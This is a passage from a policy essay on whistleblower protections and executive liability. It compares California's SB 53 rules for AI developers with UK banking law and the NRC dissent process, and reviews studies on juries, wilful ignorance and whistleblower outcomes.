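The OpenAI reviewers who reportedly wanted to call the police about Van Rootselaar would have had no protection under this part of the law, even if it had been in force, because she killed and injured fewer than 50 people and did it herself. In a more recent case, described in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason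 for her dismissal, harm to children from a chatbot would rarely count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

An employee is in a stronger position if she can point to a broken rule. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which is older than SB 53 and covers every industry, forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. She can report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that she is protected even if the recipient already knew of the violation. This matters for written warnings because employees often send them to a boss who already knows about the problem.

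SB 53 gives employees more violations to report by requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If a company skips a test it committed to in its framework, any employee can report the breach without estimating how many people might die. This partly addresses a problem in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, where OpenAI may have broken no rule by rejecting its reviewers' advice.

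### How a report reaches officers and directors

Large developers must let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once each quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

The quarterly duty produces a dated written warning and a list of senior people who should have received it, which is much of what a prosecutor or plaintiff would otherwise have to look for. The employee doesn't have to confront any of those people, and an executive who wants to sideline her has to find out who she is. Dismissing her would not stop the report from reaching the board.

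This may matter most for punitive damages, which a California company owes only if someone senior was involved in the misconduct. SB 53 does not make executives personally liable. Its penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. So an executive's knowledge would matter mainly under other laws, such as those on manslaughter.

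The quarterly duty can produce less knowledge than it seems to promise. A company that shares reports on 2 January and 30 June has shared them once in each quarter, so a report filed on 3 January could wait almost six months. Miller's email at Uber preceded the fatal crash by five days. The law also doesn't define "shared", so placing a report in a folder of board papers might satisfy it without proving that anybody had read the report.

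An exception meant to prevent cover-ups creates another problem. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. An employee who writes that the chief executive is ignoring a danger may therefore release the company from its duty to show the chief executive her report. If she wants proof that the chief executive knew, she should describe the danger without the accusation.

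The officers also receive the company's response, which may conclude that there is no serious danger. Such a response gives them a defence, but a weak one if it is two lines long and doesn't address the measurements in the report.

### Remedies and gaps

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company herself (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. If she wins, she can recover her lawyers' fees.

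A covered employee in California can also ask for an injunction while the case continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the order stays in force during any appeal. For someone trying to stop a dangerous release, this could matter more than damages, because an order that returns her to work lets her keep objecting. She can go straight to a judge, whereas Lochridge had to wait for a federal investigator who never began the investigation.

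State fines are much weaker. The Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, which adds almost nothing to the price of sidelining in the earlier numerical example. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) also objects that SB 53 does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, although employees can still use remedies under other California laws.

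The most important omission from California's AI law is contractors, whom AI developers often hire to test models for dangerous abilities. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft described protections for both employees and contractors. Late amendments narrowed who was eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). New York's general whistleblower law protects contractors, and LawAI notes that it covers danger to even a single person.

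The two belief standards in SB 53 also put employees at risk. Anyone entitled to use the anonymous channel needs only good faith to do so, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An honest employee with thin evidence may therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her employer identifies and dismisses her. The employer could easily identify her, because the law does not prohibit a company from looking for the report's author, and only a handful of people may have seen the test results she describes.

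The new protections came too late for Kim, whom xAI dismissed in September 2025. It is not yet known how many people have used them since. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of the staff reports his office has reviewed, but the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. Companies do not have to publish how many reports they receive through their own channels, so outsiders may never learn whether those channels work.

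### Bank executives in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom introduced its Senior Managers Regime on 7 March 2016. Banks must give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, which makes it harder for executives to blame one another. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine her for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, without having to prove that she knew about it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB Bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 over his oversight of a failed computer migration.

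A new crime came into force on the same day. Under section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, a prosecutor must prove four things:

1. A senior manager took or agreed to a decision about how to run the business, or failed to take steps she could have taken to prevent it.
2. She was aware at the time of a risk that carrying out the decision might cause the institution to fail.
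3. Her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in her position.
4. Carrying out the decision caused the failure.

The offence covers banks, building societies and the larger investment firms. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, according to Doyle's *The Reckless Senior Banker*.

A written warning would help to prove awareness, but that is the easier part to prove. Bankers know that almost any big loan or acquisition carries some risk of ruin, and section 36 does not require the risk to be substantial. The warning would be more useful on the third element, because a manager who overrides her chief risk officer without answering his figures looks much worse than one who made the same decision with everybody's support.

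The first element also gives her colleagues a reason to object. A senior manager who thinks a decision is reckless but says nothing may commit the crime herself if she could have taken steps to prevent the decision. Having her dissent recorded in the minutes would help her defence and give the others a warning they could not deny having heard.

The last element makes the offence hard to use. Prosecutors have to wait for a bank to fail and then show that one decision caused the failure, although banks usually fail after years of decisions by many people. City A.M.'s *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called the offence "an unworkable paper tiger" on the day it took effect. Prosecutors appear not to have used it in its first eight years. That doesn't tell us much about deterrence, because few of the institutions covered by the offence have failed. The best-known failure in that period was Silicon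 Valley Bank's British subsidiary in 2023, whose trouble began at its American parent.

British regulators have had more success with a case about a warning. In 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters about a senior employee it had recruited. Jes Staley, the chief executive, asked the bank's security team to find out who had written one of them. The team did not identify the writer. In 2018 regulators fined Staley £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, though he kept his job. The regulators did not have to prove that a bank had failed or that the letter was true.

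UK financial regulators now require large banks to have a whistleblowing channel and a non-executive director, known as the whistleblowers' champion, who oversees it. California's SB 53 also requires a channel but does not require a company to name anyone accountable for it.

### Differing Professional Opinions at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Its Differing Professional Opinion process is open to its own staff but not to engineers who work at the plants. An employee who disagrees with an official position on a technical or policy matter submits a written opinion describing the prevailing view, her disagreement with it, and what could happen if the commission does not adopt her position.

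A small panel then reviews the case, and the employee can propose candidates for one of its seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who must send her a written decision, and she can appeal to a more senior official. If she wants the file made public, the commission can release it after removing sensitive material.

Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the California coast, used the process in 2013 to argue that the plant should not operate until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The NRC rejected his opinion and, in September 2014, his appeal. The plant kept running, but officials had to explain in writing why they thought he was wrong, and outside engineers could read both sides. No one who received Ross's, Lochridge's or Miller's warnings had to give a written explanation.

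The NRC's own studies of how it treats dissent have found that some employees fear reprisal, and that some who filed objections believed doing so had hurt their appraisals or careers. These beliefs are weak evidence of retaliation. But fear can keep employees from using the process whether or not it is justified, and a formal right to an answer does not remove that fear.

The process shows that an organisation can be made to give reasons without a threat of prison, although the reasons may not change the decision. We can learn little from it about criminal liability, because the officials who answer dissenters do not run the plants, and nobody expects to prosecute them if a reactor fails.

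### What each regime makes compulsory

| | SB 53, large AI developers | British rules for large banks | NRC process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receiving the warning | An anonymous channel for covered employees | A whistleblowing channel | A formal written submission |
| A named owner | None | The whistleblowers' champion for the channel, and a senior manager for each area | The senior manager who decides the case |
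| An answer | Monthly updates to the author | Feedback where feasible and appropriate | A written decision with a right of appeal |
| Informing the top | Reports and responses, at least quarterly | At least a yearly report to the board on how the channel works | An appeal can reach the commission's top officials |
| Protection | A lawsuit with a favourable burden of proof | A claim in an employment tribunal | A policy against retaliation and federal employment law |

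Of the three, SB 53 is the best at informing senior people, and the NRC process is the best at making someone address the substance of a warning. Under SB 53, a company could repeat "we are still investigating" in its monthly updates until it has released the model. If California required a named officer to sign a decision with reasons, an employee would get both benefits. The officer could not claim to have missed the warning, and her reasons would be on record from the start.

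### Whether channels fill up with defensive warnings

Critics object that if a written warning protects its author, everyone will write one. Executives would then receive hundreds of warnings, most of them trivial, and might miss the serious ones. The warnings would also be weaker evidence, because an executive could plausibly say she had overlooked one among 200.

Banks must report suspicious transactions. If the fines for missing a criminal are too high, banks report almost everything, and the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. American banks now file millions of suspicious transaction reports a year.

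Employees under SB 53 have less reason to write defensive warnings. They aren't fined for staying silent, and an anonymous report does little to protect its author from blame unless she later admits to writing it. The high threshold for danger should also limit the number of reports, though it excludes some that deserve attention. Middle managers are more likely to write defensive warnings, because they can protect themselves by forwarding every complaint to their boss.

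A company can limit the damage by sorting reports before executives read them. In an invented example, an officer has five hours a quarter to read 200 reports, four of which are serious. That gives her 90 seconds for each, and if she recognises 30% of the serious ones, she will catch 1.2 on average. If a review team instead chooses 20 reports for her, including three of the serious ones, she has 15 minutes for each. If she then recognises 80% of the serious ones, she will catch 2.4 on average. She will also find it harder to claim she overlooked a report that the team marked as urgent.

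But the team will miss one of the four, and a team that wants to please the officer may miss more. It would be safer to let the team rank reports without removing any, so that officers also get a full list with a line describing each one. SB 53 arguably requires something like this already, because companies must share the actual disclosures.

Asking for specific information also helps. The NRC's requirement to state the consequences of being wrong takes little time for an engineer who has thought about a danger, and it deters someone who only wants a complaint on file. But a form may shut out early worries that nobody can yet describe precisely. A company could accept those too and rank them separately. California faces a similar problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists how the state sorts information about AI incidents among the choices that will shape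 its risk management for years.

### Pending laws in the United States and protection in Europe

No federal law specifically protects AI employees who report dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. Protection would not depend on a minimum number of casualties. The last category comes close to protecting people who report an override.

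The bill would mainly punish retaliation, so it would make sidelining whistleblowers riskier without guaranteeing that a warning reaches the chief executive. Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

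Another federal proposal could displace SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require developers of the largest models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a sponsor of the wider package said it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Employees could lose their reporting channel if the federal version did not include one.

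The European Union has broader rules. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months. The directive protects contractors, as well as relatives of the person reporting who might suffer retaliation at work. It also restricts who can learn that person's identity, which SB 53 does not. But it covers only breaches of particular laws, so someone worried about a danger that involves no such breach may have no protection. Companies also don't have to pass each report to their directors.

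The Sanders–Casar and Hawley–Murphy bills on liability for AI companies and their executives have not become law either. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for legislation on the safety of frontier models, but warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

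## What experiments, surveys and models show

The bills that would send AI executives to prison are based on the assumption that people punish a known danger more heavily than one nobody noticed. The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested a similar idea after observing that American juries seemed to punish carmakers for having calculated the costs and benefits of a safety improvement.

### How mock jurors punish a recorded risk

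In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 jury-eligible adults a short case about a car whose electrical system had caused fatal burns. A safer design would have cost $400 per vehicle and prevented ten deaths, at $4 million per life saved. Every participant read that the victims' families had already received $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since changed the design. They then read standard instructions on punitive damages and said whether they would award any and how much.

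The groups read different accounts of the company's earlier decision. A follow-up study in *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) added more versions. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises the results of both studies.

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thought there might be some risk, but made no analysis | 85% | $1 million |
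| Weighed cost against risk, valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Did the same, using the road-safety regulator's value of $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Never used a staff engineer's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
| Used an analysis, and explained how earlier ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

Most participants wanted to punish the company even when it had done no analysis, so a record of analysis could not change that share much. It mainly affected the size of the award. The abstract of Viscusi's discussion paper says that analyses also made awards more frequent, but his 2015 summary doesn't support that.

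The most careful company fared worst. It used the government's figure of $3 million per life, which meant that a fix costing $4 million per life was not worth making. Viscusi suspects that jurors started from that $3 million and felt they had to award well above it to teach the company a lesson.

The engineer's analysis is the closest these experiments come to a written warning. With it, the median award was three times as large as when the company had made no analysis. The difference between 85% and 89% could easily be chance, because only about 100 people read each version in the follow-up. The engineer weighed costs against benefits but did not object, and his figures may even have supported the company's choice. Jurors might be harsher on a manager who overrode a plain objection, but none of these versions included one.

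The last row is relevant to the defence that a company had good reasons for overriding a warning. Jurors read that similar analyses had led the company to reinforce its doors and add stability controls, and that it had chosen other design changes that might save more lives for less money. Their median award matched the one for a company that had done no analysis. Good reasons can apparently cancel the extra penalty for having written the risk down, though three-quarters of participants still wanted to punish the company.

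In all these cases, a company would pay the award. A juror willing to make a carmaker pay $10 million might hesitate to imprison one of its managers, and would have to apply a higher standard of proof.

### How far the results apply to real trials

In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson (2003) reviewed a book that collects these and related experiments. He found most of the measured effects convincing but thought the book's interpretation was slanted against juries. He mentioned that ExxonMobil partly sponsored the research but did not discount the research for that reason.

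The percentages in the table are far too high to describe real trials. Feigenson cites a study of 74 counties in which juries awarded punitive damages in 8.6% of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won between 1988 and 1990. Mock jurors read only a page or two in which the danger is already established, and nobody argues for the defence at length. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

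The experiments in the table also tested people individually, while real jurors deliberate as a group. In another experiment in the book, deliberation made awards larger and less predictable, which makes it harder for an executive or her company's lawyers to predict what a memo would cost in damages.

Viscusi treats many of the awards as mistakes because the companies had declined fixes that cost more than they were worth. Feigenson replies that jurors may simply put a higher value on safety than the one in Viscusi's formula. In one experiment, an airline had declined to spend $2,000 on a cargo door when the expected loss was $1,500, and 84% of mock jurors wanted to punish it. Of about 90 judges who answered the same questions, some 30% voted for punitive damages overall, and 69% did in the version where 290 people died. Judges were more restrained than jurors, but many also punished a company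 for accepting a small, known chance of disaster. Whether economists would call the punishment an error makes little difference to an executive deciding whether to override a warning.

Hindsight makes the defence's problem worse. In another experiment, participants read about a railroad that wanted to carry toxic herbicides along a mountain track that federal safety officials had declared hazardous. A third of those told that no accident had happened yet would have kept the trains off the track, while two-thirds of those told that a train had crashed and spilled its load wanted punitive damages. The second group also thought an accident had been more likely from the start. Feigenson notes that the two groups received somewhat different information, which makes the comparison less reliable, but many other studies have found the same bias.

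### What happened in actual car cases

MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought Viscusi's result should surprise nobody who remembered the Ford Pinto. Ford was prosecuted unsuccessfully in Indiana and was also sued over a rear-end collision in which a Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly injuring a thirteen-year-old passenger. Ford had estimated that a design change would cost $137.5 million and bring $49.6 million in benefits, valuing each burn death at $200,000. The analysis covered fires after rollovers, not rear-end crashes, a mismatch that would have mattered more in a homicide case. The plaintiffs still used it to show that Ford was callous, and the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which a court later cut to $3.5 million.

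In a similar memo from 1973, the General Motors (GM) engineer Edward Ivey calculated that preventing all deaths from fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car to the company, though he added that a human life was really beyond value. The memo resurfaced in 1999, when a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a fire in a Chevrolet. The plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. In an earlier case about GM trucks, the jurors a journalist interviewed kept saying "they knew".

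These cases show that a record can be very damaging decades after it was written. They can't show how often that happens, because Viscusi was looking for cases in which a jury had punished a company that had analysed a risk. In one of his examples, however, a Texas court threw out a punitive award against Ford over a seat-belt part, because the part was consistent with what the regulator's own analysis had found acceptable.

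### Whether it pays not to look

If recorded knowledge makes punishment heavier, an executive may prefer not to have it. *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2014) tested this in the laboratory with a modified dictator game, in which one player decides how much money another receives.

In an example with invented amounts, the dictator gets $6 from option A and $5 from option B. He doesn't know whether A leaves the other player with $1 or $5. He can find out for free before he chooses, or he can pick A without looking. A third player then sees what he did and the result, and can take money from him.

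The third players gave less punishment to dictators who caused an unfair result in ignorance than to those who looked first and caused the same result. But they also punished the refusal to look. A dictator who chose blindly and happened to do no harm received more punishment than one who had checked first.

The experiment suggests that ordinary people partly excuse deliberate ignorance even when they can see that it was deliberate. Courts are stricter in principle, since they treat a willfully blind defendant as having known. Jurors might therefore be somewhat reluctant to convict even if the judge instructs them correctly. In a real trial, the prosecutor would also have to prove that the executive chose not to look, whereas the third player in the experiment could see that choice.

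It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a fatal accident, because the other player in the laboratory loses only a few dollars and the dictator has no professional duty to investigate. Viscusi's mock jurors, who were judging deaths, still wanted to punish the company that had made no analysis, but less heavily than the companies that had. Both experiments suggest that an executive who doesn't investigate a risk would be punished less, but not that she would escape punishment.

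### Whether internal reports help the company

Executives might still want warnings if receiving them prevents trouble. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, compared American companies by how many reports employees made through internal systems. Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less over them.

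This is encouraging because one might expect companies with many reports to do worse in court, since each report is a record that a plaintiff might find. Any harm the records did was apparently too small to reverse the pattern.

The reports may not have prevented lawsuits, though. A well-run company is likely to have both employees who trust the reporting system and fewer things worth suing over, so the same pattern would appear even if nobody ever read a report. Statistical controls for size and industry help, but no database records whether managers listen. Companies may also use the reports to settle grievances before an outsider hears of them, which lowers the number of lawsuits without making any product safer.

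Reports in such systems cover many subjects besides safety, from harassment to accounting. The penalties also fell on companies. An early warning can be good for shareholders, who would rather fix a problem than pay for it, but bad for the manager who would have to explain why she hadn't acted on it. So the study supports a board that wants more reports, but provides little evidence about a chief executive with a personal reason to avoid them.

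### What happens to the people who report

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from lists of notable cases on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases, which include Lochridge's, date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
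| --- | --- |
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Harm to the person's career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on the career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to the career | 17–30% |

The lower figure in each range counts only the confirmed cases, and the upper figure adds those in which the facts were unclear. Dismissal was less common than the cases of Lochridge and Kim might suggest, and harassment was a little more common. Only four of the 30 (13%) are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them were later exposed.

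With only thirty cases, a figure of 57% could be off by about 18 percentage points in either direction, even if the sample were drawn at random from all whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled famous people whose reports had succeeded. They think this explains much of the low figure for anonymity, since an anonymous source is less likely to become well known.

Fame probably distorts the 57% figure for retaliation too. Suppose that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and their employers punish 100 of them. If one in ten of the punished employees becomes famous, but only one in a hundred of the others, the famous group contains ten who were punished and nine who were not. A researcher who studied only that group would find a retaliation rate of 53%, although the true rate was 10%. The real numbers are unknown, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to much lower.

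The same caution applies to what these people did next. Half of them first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside. These figures may overstate how often internal warnings fail, because a warning that a company acted on straight away would seldom have made anyone famous.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who had exposed frauds at large American companies. Most of the employees they could name had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. Starting from frauds avoids choosing people for their fame, but it leaves out frauds that stayed hidden and warnings that companies dealt with quietly. An accountant who reports a fraud is accusing somebody of a crime, which may provoke a harsher response than an engineer's report about a valve.

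Neither study can establish how often employees suffer for putting something in writing, which an employee deciding whether to do so needs to know. But employees act on what they expect. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 43% of people had worried about retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. All of them reported anyway. These fears and doubts may well have been stronger among colleagues who kept quiet.

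### How people write when outsiders may read it later

Employees who expect a prosecutor to read their messages can change what they write without lying. *Subversive Conversations*, by the economists Nemanja Antić, Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, models colleagues who must pool information to make a decision, while an outsider with different aims can read the exchange and punish them for the result. The order in which the colleagues speak can protect them.

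In a hypothetical case, an engineer and her manager each know of zero, one or two faults in a product, with all three numbers equally likely. They want to launch unless there are four faults in total. A prosecutor will act if the expected total, based on the record, is three or more.

If both write down how many faults they know of, launching with three gets them into trouble. So the engineer writes first and says only whether she knows of two.

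- If she writes "fewer than two", the total cannot reach four and they launch. Someone reading the record would estimate 1.5 faults, because hers average 0.5 and his average one.
- If she writes "two", the manager says only whether he also knows of two. If he answers "fewer than two", they launch, and the record suggests 2.5 faults.

Each of them tells the truth and stops as soon as the decision is clear. They make exactly the decisions they wanted, including launches with three faults, and the record for a launch never reaches the prosecutor's limit.

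This method preserves the manager's deniability only if he and the engineer want the same thing. An engineer who disagrees with the launch can end that deniability by writing "I have found two faults and you have told me of one". This gives her leverage, but it also gives him a good reason to hold the conversation with somebody else, even if he bears her no ill will. When the two do cooperate, every message is true and sounds routine, so a court would have trouble telling their exchange from ordinary brevity.

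The prosecutor could respond by demanding exact numbers or by treating vagueness as suspicious. A rule that made employees state everything they knew before any decision would stop this exchange, as long as someone could check what they knew.

Companies also shape this behaviour by telling staff how to write, as Google, Meta and GM have done. In a confidential memo, which became public when GM settled with the road-safety regulator over faulty ignition switches, the company asked staff for "engineering results, facts, and judgments" and listed words to avoid. These included "deathtrap" and "you're toast", but also "defect", "problem" and "safety". Engineers who follow the list have to describe a defect without calling it one, and readers may not recognise it.

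GM's faulty ignition switches could stop airbags from inflating. In 2005 an engineering manager emailed colleagues that a better switch would cost ninety cents per vehicle, plus $400,000 for machinery. GM officials classed the problem as one of "convenience", and the company did not recall the cars until 2014. Viscusi found no sign that GM had made a proper risk analysis of the switch. In decades of earlier verdicts, plaintiffs had used carmakers' own calculations against them. Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits probably helped to create the culture at GM, though he says the causal link is not known.

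Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the same problem at AI developers. He generally favours holding them liable for negligence, but argues that the threat of lawsuits will discourage them from investigating and disclosing dangers that hardly anyone else can study. He concludes that the government or independent experts need the power to ensure that developers look for risks. He predicts this effect but doesn't measure it. It should be stronger for an executive who could go to prison because of what she knew.

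Viscusi proposes a narrower remedy. If a company followed federal methods and found that a safety measure cost more than it was worth, plaintiffs could not introduce the analysis against it. The company would get no protection if the analysis favoured the measure and it still refused to adopt it. This would keep well-founded warnings usable in court and make it less risky for companies to investigate hazards. But a company that wanted protection could assign the analysis to the engineer most likely to find a small risk.

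### The experiment that would test the argument directly

None of these studies measures whether a written warning changes an executive's decision when she could personally be prosecuted. The juror and dictator-game experiments concern how people punish, and the whistleblowing studies concern the people who report.

A direct test could put working managers in charge of a simulated product and give each a subordinate who learns of a danger. Researchers would randomly assign each manager to lose her fee after any accident, or only if she had known of the danger. They would also vary whether the subordinate can write to her or only speak. Each manager could fix the product, launch it, order a review, or replace the subordinate before hearing from him.

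If written warnings give subordinates leverage, they should lead to more fixes than spoken ones, especially where the penalty depends on what the manager knew. But that rule could also lead managers to replace more subordinates before any warning arrives. Since both could happen at once, the researchers would have to count how many dangerous products reached the market to see which effect was larger.

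The threat of losing a fee in an experiment does not reproduce the threat of prison, and participants playing managers have no career or company to protect. Studying real executives would be better, and a legislature that changed an offence from "knew" to "should have known" would give researchers a natural comparison. But prosecutions of executives are rare, and researchers would have no record of warnings that people were too afraid to write.
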